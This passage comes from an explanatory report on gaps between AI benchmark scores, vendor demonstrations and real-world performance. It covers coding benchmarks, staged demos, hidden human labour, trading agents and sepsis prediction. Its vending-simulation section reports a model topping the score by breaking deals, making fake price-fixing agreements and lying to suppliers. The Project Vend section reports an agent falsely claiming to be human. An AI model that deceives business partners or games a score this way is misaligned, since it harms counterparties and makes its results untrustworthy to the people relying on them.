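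METR's margin of error for the gap, about 5 points either way, leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one reviewer covered pytest, so the study can't show whether pytest's larger gap came from the project's standards or the reviewer's.

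The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests mainly because of poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the reported problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

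Overly strict reviewing doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes roughly met that bar, but the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer scores (standard error 5.5), which wasn't significant at the 5% level. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available when released. In scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

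### Why the gap is not a ceiling

METR's study gave each agent one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. An agent that ignores a project's naming rules might follow them once someone points them out, and METR expects that better instructions would prevent many of the rejections. METR also says the results don't show a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. But if a buyer's staff have to provide that feedback, the benchmark score doesn't include the time they spend on it.

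Maintainers also couldn't run the automatic checks they usually rely on during the review, and METR tested only one harness. Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. It deleted their leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking tests.

Newer models may do better. In *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an online discussion of the trend in acceptance rates, one commenter objected that the study missed a noticeable improvement around Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

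On the other hand, the gap may be wider for bigger jobs. The human solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier exercise with 18 tasks, the average was over 500 lines, and METR (2025) reports that the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. That exercise used a single model, and METR's own staff reviewed its code.

### Tests that reject valid work

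Graders also reject work that a customer would accept. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

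OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the full 500. An agent can still pass some of the flawed problems if it saw the original solution in training.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that let incomplete work through. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the other tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of that 80.3% must have come from broken tasks.

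Automatic tests can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones, and these errors can partly cancel out. VentureBeat reports that an audit by Datacurve found SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. At those rates, an agent that solves half of the tasks would score about 42% (0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 8.5%), and one that solves 10% would score about 15%. Scores would be too high for agents that solve fewer than about 26% of the tasks and too low for agents that solve more. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark and used an AI model to judge the solutions, so its error rates need independent confirmation.

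False rejections could have distorted METR's study too, because its main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of the problems. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. However, METR didn't choose the sample at random, and with only 27 problems, the true rate could be nearly 20%.

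FrontierCode, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, is designed to reduce both kinds of error. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write the tasks and acceptance criteria, and a change scores zero if it fails any requirement they would insist on. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. But the benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and an AI model judges code quality.

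### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index uses human judges instead. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. Judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good.

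The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, when leading models were solving more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Animating an advertisement and fixing a bug are different jobs, so the difference between those scores doesn't measure how lenient automatic graders are.

A fairer comparison needs human and automatic graders to assess the same work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes such a test. The Center, which created the index with Scale AI, built an AI judge and adjusted its threshold until it matched the human average for four earlier models. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

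| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, average | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge inflated the newer models' scores by a factor of two to three, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. A buyer could use it to compare products, but not to estimate how much of the work a product would complete. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this, and AI agents still struggle to use that software.

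Scores judged by people can also become outdated quickly. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. A buyer still relying on the October 2025 result would have underestimated the best available agent by nearly 39 points, more than the gap METR measured between tests and maintainers. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on 59% of projects.

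Better models account for only part of this rise. For the July results, the Center gave agents up to 24 hours per project and a computer with over 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft so that the first could improve it. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A buyer who gives the same model less time and fewer tools may get worse results.

Corrections for lenient grading become outdated too. The AI judge was accurate for the models used to adjust it but badly wrong for newer ones. METR's 24-point figure is likewise based on models from 2024 and 2025, so subtracting it from a late-2026 score could correct too much or too little.

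### Whether the tools save time

Even a perfect grader wouldn't show whether an agent saves its buyer time. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and an agent succeeds on half of its attempts. If staff spend 15 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, then redo the failures by hand, the average task takes 45 minutes. If instructing and checking take 40 minutes, the average rises to 70 minutes and the agent wastes time, even though its success rate is the same.

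In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19% without their noticing, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising now that it knows how many of those solutions maintainers would reject.

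METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both margins of error include zero. They run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new developers.

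The true benefit was probably larger, because developers who liked AI had become reluctant to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours but would take a person 20 hours. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

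METR therefore calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers might matter. The overall saving was about 6%, but it rose to about 20% under assumptions the analyst chose to favour a large effect.

People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut the time per task by 67%. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. These answers don't directly contradict the trial, which measured speed rather than value and covered a different group. But METR doubts the benefits are as large as people reported. Its own staff gave the lowest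 estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

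## Demonstrations that are staged, edited or assisted by people

A vendor has even more control over a demonstration than over a benchmark score. It picks the task, prepares the surroundings, repeats the task until it goes well and edits the recording. People the audience can't see may also do some of the work.

The truck maker Nikola is an extreme case of prepared surroundings. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of US fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a promotional video in which a Nikola prototype seemed to drive along a road. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said the prototype was rolling down a slope. Nikola agreed to pay a $125 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

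Most staging is milder than that, and some of it is ordinary good preparation.

### One clean run in ten

Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly on 30% of its attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a crew that films ten attempts has about a 97% chance of filming at least one success. That 97% is the robot's pass@10, but the viewer sees only one attempt and doesn't know about the other nine.

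| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a clean run in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Retakes hide the differences between products. Given ten attempts, a robot that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly both produce a good video. A buyer who watched one attempt by each would learn more, because the better robot is three times as likely to succeed.

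Cuts help the vendor even more than retakes. If the robot has to do five such chores in a row without a mistake, it will succeed about once in 400 attempts. If the crew instead films each chore separately and allows ten attempts at each, it has an 87% chance of getting all five clips, which look like one smooth performance when joined.

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but engineers can improve the odds by fixing a problem between takes, or a fault in the setup can spoil every take. Editors can also speed up the footage so that a ten-minute chore appears to take one minute, which hides how long the buyer will have to wait.

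### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through streets and along a highway, then parking. According to Fortune (2023), the video runs nearly four minutes, and the man in the driver's seat never touches the wheel. The opening text said he was there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself." Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video on Twitter with the words "no human input at all".

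The New York Times reported in 2021, citing anonymous sources, that Tesla had mapped the route for a filmed demonstration in advance and that a car had crashed during filming. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, confirmed much of this under oath in July 2022, in a lawsuit over a driver's death in a 2018 Model X crash. According to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal (2023), the car followed a predetermined route using a 3D map Tesla had made. Drivers took over during test runs, and a car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while parking itself.

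Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system" and did not show what a production car could do at the time. The video was still on Tesla's website when Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023.

Tesla's filings with California give some idea of how many attempts it needed. Companies testing self-driving cars there must report disengagements, when a human driver has to take control. Harris reports in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Tesla's cars had 182 disengagements in 550 autonomous miles in 2016, or one every three miles. All but a handful involved four cars over one long weekend in October, "possibly" during the filming of a promotional video. Consumer Watchdog is more definite, attributing 96% of the miles to three rainy days that Tesla used mainly to film advertising footage.

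If takeovers happened at random at that rate, about one in 27 ten-mile drives would have none. The 550 miles would have allowed 55 such drives, about two of them without a takeover. This is only a rough illustration, because companies counted disengagements in different ways and cautious drivers may have taken over when they didn't need to. But it shows that a company can film a flawless drive within a few days even if its car needs help every three miles.

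### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video it had made by giving Gemini still images and typed prompts, as it confirmed to the BBC (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*). The video made Gemini seem to watch and reply aloud in real time as a person talked to it while drawing, handling objects and doing magic tricks.

Some of those prompts contained a lot of help. Google described a game to Gemini in which the player points to countries on a map, and gave it examples of a right and a wrong answer. In the video, Gemini appears to invent the game. For another scene, Google gave the model a photo of a rubber duck and a typed note that it squeaked when squeezed. The video shows a person squeezing the duck and Gemini then working out that it will float.

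Google published these methods on the same day as the video. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post by a creative director at Google, shows how much the prompts mattered. Given only a photo of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors only when given all three hand positions together and a hint that this was a game. For the trick with a ball under three cups, Google's prompt included the ball's starting position and two worked examples of a swap. Chen wrote that Gemini didn't always get this trick right and sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

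Few viewers would have known this. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the video opened with the notice "Sequences shortened throughout". The description below it mentioned reduced delays and shortened answers and linked to Chen's post, but viewers had to click "more" to see those details. A viewer who read both notices but didn't follow the link would have learned that the video was edited for speed, but would still have believed that Gemini was watching a live video.

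Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" because all its prompts and responses were real. The Decoder (2023) criticised the staging but accepted that Gemini had the underlying abilities. Both points are fair, but the video gave the impression that Gemini could use those abilities through live speech and video, without anyone choosing frames or typing hints.

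The National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's performance and speed. Google agreed to unlist the video, so it no longer appears in searches but people can still watch it alongside the explanatory post. The watchdog closed the matter without ruling on the claims, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

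### Devin outside the demonstration

Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described it as a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. A launch video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork by itself.

Three developers at the research company Answer.AI later spent a month giving Devin their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists all 20 tasks. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. It failed all five tasks that involved changing an existing project. When a developer asked for something that a hosting service didn't support, Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features the service didn't have. Another developer spent several hours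 working through Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes.

The first two tasks went well, but only one of the remaining 18 did. So a short trial can mislead even when the customer sets the tasks and nobody stages anything. The team couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed.

One failure would have looked like a success on video. Devin produced a web page meant to demonstrate a custom colour theme, and the page looked right. When the developer tried to change the colours, they found that the theme did nothing and the page was using the default one.

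None of this shows that Cognition faked its video. At launch, the company also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems in its SWE-bench test, about three times as many as earlier systems. In Answer.AI's test, Devin succeeded on 15% of 20 tasks. The two rates are close partly by coincidence, because the tasks were different and a sample of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. But a buyer who ignored the video and read the benchmark score would have expected Devin to fail most of the time, as it did in Answer.AI's test.

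*Testing Devin*, a blog post by tuliren (2024), describes a second small trial with similar results. Devin tried ten tasks on a company's chat application at a total cost of $212, and it completed one fully and another in part. Four months later, tuliren (2025) still thought Devin failed at slightly complex work, but had begun paying $500 a month to use it on personal projects and called this a good investment. An agent that often fails can be worth its price if its owner has many small jobs and can discard the failures with little effort.

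Devin has changed since both trials. Cognition's own review of 2025, republished by its partner WWT, reports that the rate at which users merged Devin's code changes doubled over the year.

### When people do the work

In the Tesla, Gemini and Devin demonstrations, the software did at least part of what viewers saw. Hidden workers can make a product seem to work even when the software does almost nothing.

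Nate was a shopping app marketed as able to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims described below are allegations.

Saniger told investors that AI placed the orders. The SEC (2025) alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered virtually all of them by hand. In February 2020, one investor's employee asked how often a person had to step in. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and above 99% for the company's target customers. In June 2021, an employee messaged him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), prosecutors allege that he used hundreds of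 contractors, restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, and told employees to keep the rate secret.

The demonstrations were interactive, and an employee of the same investor successfully used the app to buy something from an online shop. According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later. Trying the product would have made the false claim more convincing in this case, although it is normally a good precaution.

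Nate raised over $42 million, and its investors lost nearly all of it. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first about AI disclosures to move toward trial rather than settlement. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were then due in September, and a status conference was set for 5 November. The SEC's civil case had barely begun because officials first had to serve Saniger with the papers in Spain.

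Presto Automation sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the product eliminated human order taking and completed at least 95% of orders without intervention. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) reports that, in the version based on Presto's own technology, software transcribed the customer's speech, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software read the confirmation back. Workers entered every order in the original version and about 70% in a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023.

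Presto's 95% figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023, one executive objected internally that investors were hearing about this accuracy when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Later that year, Gizmodo noticed that Presto's public wording had changed from "without any human intervention" to "without any restaurant staff intervention". Presto eventually disclosed that, even on this narrower measure, its own technology averaged 85% and reached 95% or more only at certain restaurants.

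Hidden workers also make it impossible to infer the software's accuracy from the results. Suppose people enter 90% of orders and get 98% of them right, while software enters the rest and gets 80% right. Customers will see about 96% accuracy, which will fall to 80% or lower if the vendor removes the people.

Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the law again but imposed no fine, because of its poor finances and its steps to correct its disclosures (Cooley PubCo, 2025). That same month, *Presto Automation completes sale of assets to Remus Capital-led consortium* (2025) reported that the business would continue under the name Presto Phoenix. Before the sale, the company had introduced a version that used no remote workers and could pass difficult orders to restaurant staff. Its interim chief executive said that this version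 outperformed the one with human support, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*.

The SEC's case was about investors, and a restaurant might reasonably have cared less. An owner who pays a fixed price to free staff from taking orders may not mind whether software or a person abroad does the job. Presto later advertised its remote workers as an advantage. But the restaurant still has reasons to ask who does the work, because labour costs can force a vendor to raise its prices or close, a call centre can't expand as quickly as software, and customers may not expect a stranger in another country to be listening.

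### Robots with remote operators

A person wearing a headset can see through a humanoid robot's cameras and move its arms from another room. Such a demonstration can provide good evidence about the robot's body, including its grip and balance, but none that its software can work out how to pick up a glass.

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests while people assisted them remotely. Tesla didn't mention the operators in its presentation on stage. By contrast, when the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025, it told customers that they could schedule a remote operator for chores the robot couldn't yet do alone. Customers who know this can decide whether to let an operator see inside their homes.

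Remote operation can also help make a robot more autonomous, because developers can train its software on recordings of what the operators did. Buyers can't tell from a demonstration how long that will take.

### When the defence holds

Vendors can defend demonstrations by arguing that they prove a task is possible and show where a technology is heading, and that most buyers see them as a best case.

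A single success proves that a task is possible, however many takes failed, but only for the system and conditions that produced it. Tesla's video could show at most that a car could drive a route that engineers had already mapped. When a contractor typed in a purchase for Nate, it showed nothing about what the company's software could do.

A vendor can also legitimately show what it expects a product to do in the future, which is useful to a buyer planning years ahead, as long as the vendor presents the result as a prototype. Musk reportedly told staff that Tesla would present its video as a picture of what the car would be able to do, but The Drive points out that the opening text used the present tense. Customers deciding whether to buy a car in 2016 had no way of knowing that the video showed planned capabilities.

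The claim that buyers expect demonstrations to show a system at its best is hardest to defend in these cases. Experienced buyers may well assume that a video took several attempts, but they can't allow for a call centre they don't know about. The SEC's order implies that a financial analyst who covered Presto told investigators that "non-intervention" had seemed to mean no intervention by anyone. Nate's investor asked directly about human involvement and allegedly got a false answer.

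The defence is better for Gemini than for the others, at least for software developers. Chen's post gave the prompts and images, so a developer with access to the model could try them and see how often they worked, which someone who saw only the video couldn't do.

### What a vendor would need to disclose

A demonstration is much more informative if the vendor reports every attempt. If the vendor fixes the number of attempts at ten in advance and all ten succeed, that is good evidence against any success rate below about 74%, because a system with that rate would pass all ten only 5% of the time. By the same standard, a vendor would need 59 successes in a row to show that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time. If a few attempts fail, a buyer can still estimate the success rate directly from the full results.

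The recording should be continuous and at normal speed, preferably with a clock in view. The vendor should say whether the system shown is the product on sale or a prototype, and describe any preparation, such as a mapped route, a worked example or a hint.

If the audience chooses the tasks, the vendor can't pick only the few that work. The audience should reveal the tasks only when the demonstration begins, and the vendor should list any it declines. Answer.AI's two early successes suggest that a couple of tasks won't be enough. Twenty tasks still leave a wide margin of error, but they would distinguish a system that usually works from one that usually doesn't. A longer pilot on the buyer's own tasks can reduce that margin.

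Neither measure reveals hidden workers, who can complete an unexpected task in an unedited recording. The vendor has to state how many people could see or change the system's work during the demonstration, how often they did, and who employed them. That count must include people outside the customer's premises, as Presto's figures show. A buyer can also ask for logs of each human action and test the product from an account that the vendor doesn't recognise. An unfamiliar email address wouldn't have been on Nate's alleged VIP list. If a machine is supposed to work without an internet connection, the buyer can disconnect it and see whether it keeps working.

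Vendors have little reason to volunteer this information while competitors publish polished videos. A company that shows seven successes in ten attempts may look worse than one that shows a single perfect run, even if its product is far better. Buyers can remove that disadvantage by requiring the same record from every vendor they consider.

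## Conditions that change at the customer's site

A fair and fully reported test still measures a system under only one set of conditions. If the buyer's conditions differ, the system can perform worse even though it hasn't changed.

The mix of work at the customer's site often differs from the mix in the test. Suppose a service agent resolves 90% of simple requests and 40% of complicated ones. In a test with four simple requests for every complicated one, it resolves 80% of all requests. At a company where 60% of requests are complicated, it resolves 60% of all requests. The deployment gap is 20 points, although the agent handles each kind of request as well as it did in the test.

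Rare cases cause a similar problem. A test with 500 cases has about a 61% chance of missing a situation that comes up once in 1,000 cases. A company that handles 10,000 requests a month will see that situation about ten times a month.

Barton and colleagues followed trading agents in live use and found several other differences that a backtest of the model's decisions would have missed. The agents' software showed each agent a list of the three assets that had risen most, and the agents bought the third asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. A buyer whose software lists ten assets may therefore get different trades from the same model. Connections to other software also failed. In one 48-hour period, a quota error caused 24 of 35 positions to open without their protective exit orders. One agent also opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions that its owner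 had deleted.

### From a trading decision to a trade

A backtest has to assume a price for every order, and many assume that the whole order goes through at the closing price. Real traders pay more. They buy at a slightly higher price than they could sell at, and the difference is the spread. A large order uses up the best offers and pushes the price against the trader, which is called price impact. Prices can also move between the decision and the trade, and brokers and exchanges charge fees.

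Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, combines most of these costs in one formula. For a purchase, it is:

price paid = closing price × (1 + ½ × spread + 0.0002 + 0.15 × order's share of trading volume + 0.1 × price range)

For a sale, the costs are subtracted instead. The price range is the difference between the period's highest and lowest prices, divided by the closing price. If the spread is 20 basis points, the order is 1% of the volume and the price range is 2%, the four costs are 10, 2, 15 and 20 basis points. Xue's commission of 1 basis point brings the total to 48. Buying and later selling would therefore cost almost 1%, so a strategy that gains 0.5% per trade in a backtest without trading costs would lose money. An order a tenth of the size would have a price impact of only 1.5 basis points, so a trial with a small account can understate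 the cost of running the strategy with larger orders. Xue chose these settings as stress tests, so they don't estimate the costs in any particular market.

Delay can reduce returns as much as the other costs do. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports an average return of 48.6% with ideal execution, 42.3% with realistic execution and 33.0% with added delay. The fill rate fell from about 97% to 88% and then 72% across the same three conditions.

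In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) show that trading costs can change which strategy performs better. They tested a simple stand-in for an AI agent, which traded ten large US stocks in response to prices, market volatility and company events. Over 2023 and the first half of 2024, it returned 147% without costs, 131% at a cost of 10 basis points and 108% at 25. Buying and holding the stocks returned 120% in each case, so the stand-in's advantage disappears at a cost of about 17 basis points. These stocks did exceptionally well in that period, so only the comparison between the strategies is useful.

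The best-known figure for an actual AI agent comes from a one-year rerun of TradingAgents on five stocks, in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. Xu and colleagues cite this result but warn that the published data aren't detailed enough to reconstruct the portfolio's Sharpe ratio or account for every cost. The rerun shows that costs can take away about half of a modest result, but buyers can't assume the same reduction for other agents.

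Xu and colleagues also list the cost of the AI model, an expense that older trading programs didn't have. In a test by Barton and colleagues, 416 trading decisions cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus, with no measurable difference in quality. At those prices, an agent that makes one decision an hour would spend about $4,300 a year with Claude Fable 5 or $170 with Qwen3.7-plus. Those amounts are 43% and 1.7% of a $10,000 account, the usual starting balance on Barton's platform, but would be trivial for a $10 million fund.

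Costs don't lower every strategy's result by the same amount, so they can also change which product looks best. Xue ran twelve strategies on the same simulated prices, five of them using signals from language models. In a calm market, about 91% of pairs of strategies ranked in the same order under near-ideal and more realistic execution. In a volatile market with only two assets, about 60% did (chance would give 50%). One strategy fell from first place to sixth, and one based on a DeepSeek model rose from ninth to second. The DeepSeek strategy's average return rose from 5.0% to 7.6%, possibly because more realistic execution blocked some of its costly trades. However, each run covered only 12 decisions, and the margins of error were wide. With ten assets, about 92% of pairs kept the same order.

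Better execution can't make a strategy profitable if it picks bad trades. Over about seven weeks, Barton's fleet, which mostly made simulated trades without slippage, lost $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after them. Fees therefore accounted for only about a third of the loss.

Markets also react to the agents in them. All agents in an earlier competition on Barton's other platform ran on the same model and traded real money, and 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. For another token, the median interval between 438 sales was 9.5 seconds. A backtest of one agent assumes that other traders would have behaved the same whether or not it traded. That assumption fails if the vendor sells the same agent to thousands of customers who all trade at once. A simulator can include the market's response, but Xu and colleagues point out that its designers would have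 to calibrate it against real trades of a similar size.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has tested them on the same job in software and in an office. In its simulator, an agent runs a vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that simulated sales depend on the day, season, weather and price. The score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

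Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the real version, which began that year with a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money over about a month. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They also gave it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be the requirement that Claudius research prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery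 times, but its offers were more realistic.

Adding a second agent as a manager worked less well. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them.

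Claudius was still easy to mislead. It and its manager were ready to agree a fixed price for a large onion purchase in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An employee also convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. People had to sort out situations like these, deliver the goods and stack the shelves.

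These failures mostly came from conversations with customers. A simulator can include difficult customers only if its designers anticipate what those customers might try. Andon Labs has used lessons from real deployments to make the newer version of the simulator more realistic, adding dishonest suppliers and unreliable deliveries.

Scores in the simulator have kept rising, but a high score can come from behaviour that a real business couldn't tolerate. In a 2026 test with three competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that it broke 11 agreements, including fake price-fixing deals with its competitors, and lied to suppliers. The model kept the profit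 in the simulator, but a real company that did the same could lose its suppliers or face prosecution.

The difference between the simulator's profits and the office's doesn't measure a deployment gap, because the models, products and number of customers all differed, and the 2026 score comes from a version with competitors. More recent results from real shops are limited. Distill Intelligence, a news digest, reports that Mona, an agent Andon Labs put in charge of a physical business, had made 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales. Revenue alone is weak evidence of whether the business makes money.

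### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

Medicine has much better evidence, because hospitals can check predictions against what happened to their patients. In 2018, Epic, a hospital records software company, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually measure the model's accuracy as the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Epic reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83.

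*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 for the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers measured different things. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by detecting that doctors are already worried. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored warnings that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,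 said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

Michigan's result didn't apply everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model whose results ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. The first used one fixed formula for every hospital, but the second can be trained on each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic's staff told researchers that the new version scored 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

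*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version in live use on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had first trained it on its own data. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | Accuracy | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a blood count |
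|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

At two of the four sites, the model performed better than in Epic's own figures, so the deployment gap there was negative. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site. But a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many of the cases it catches at 14.

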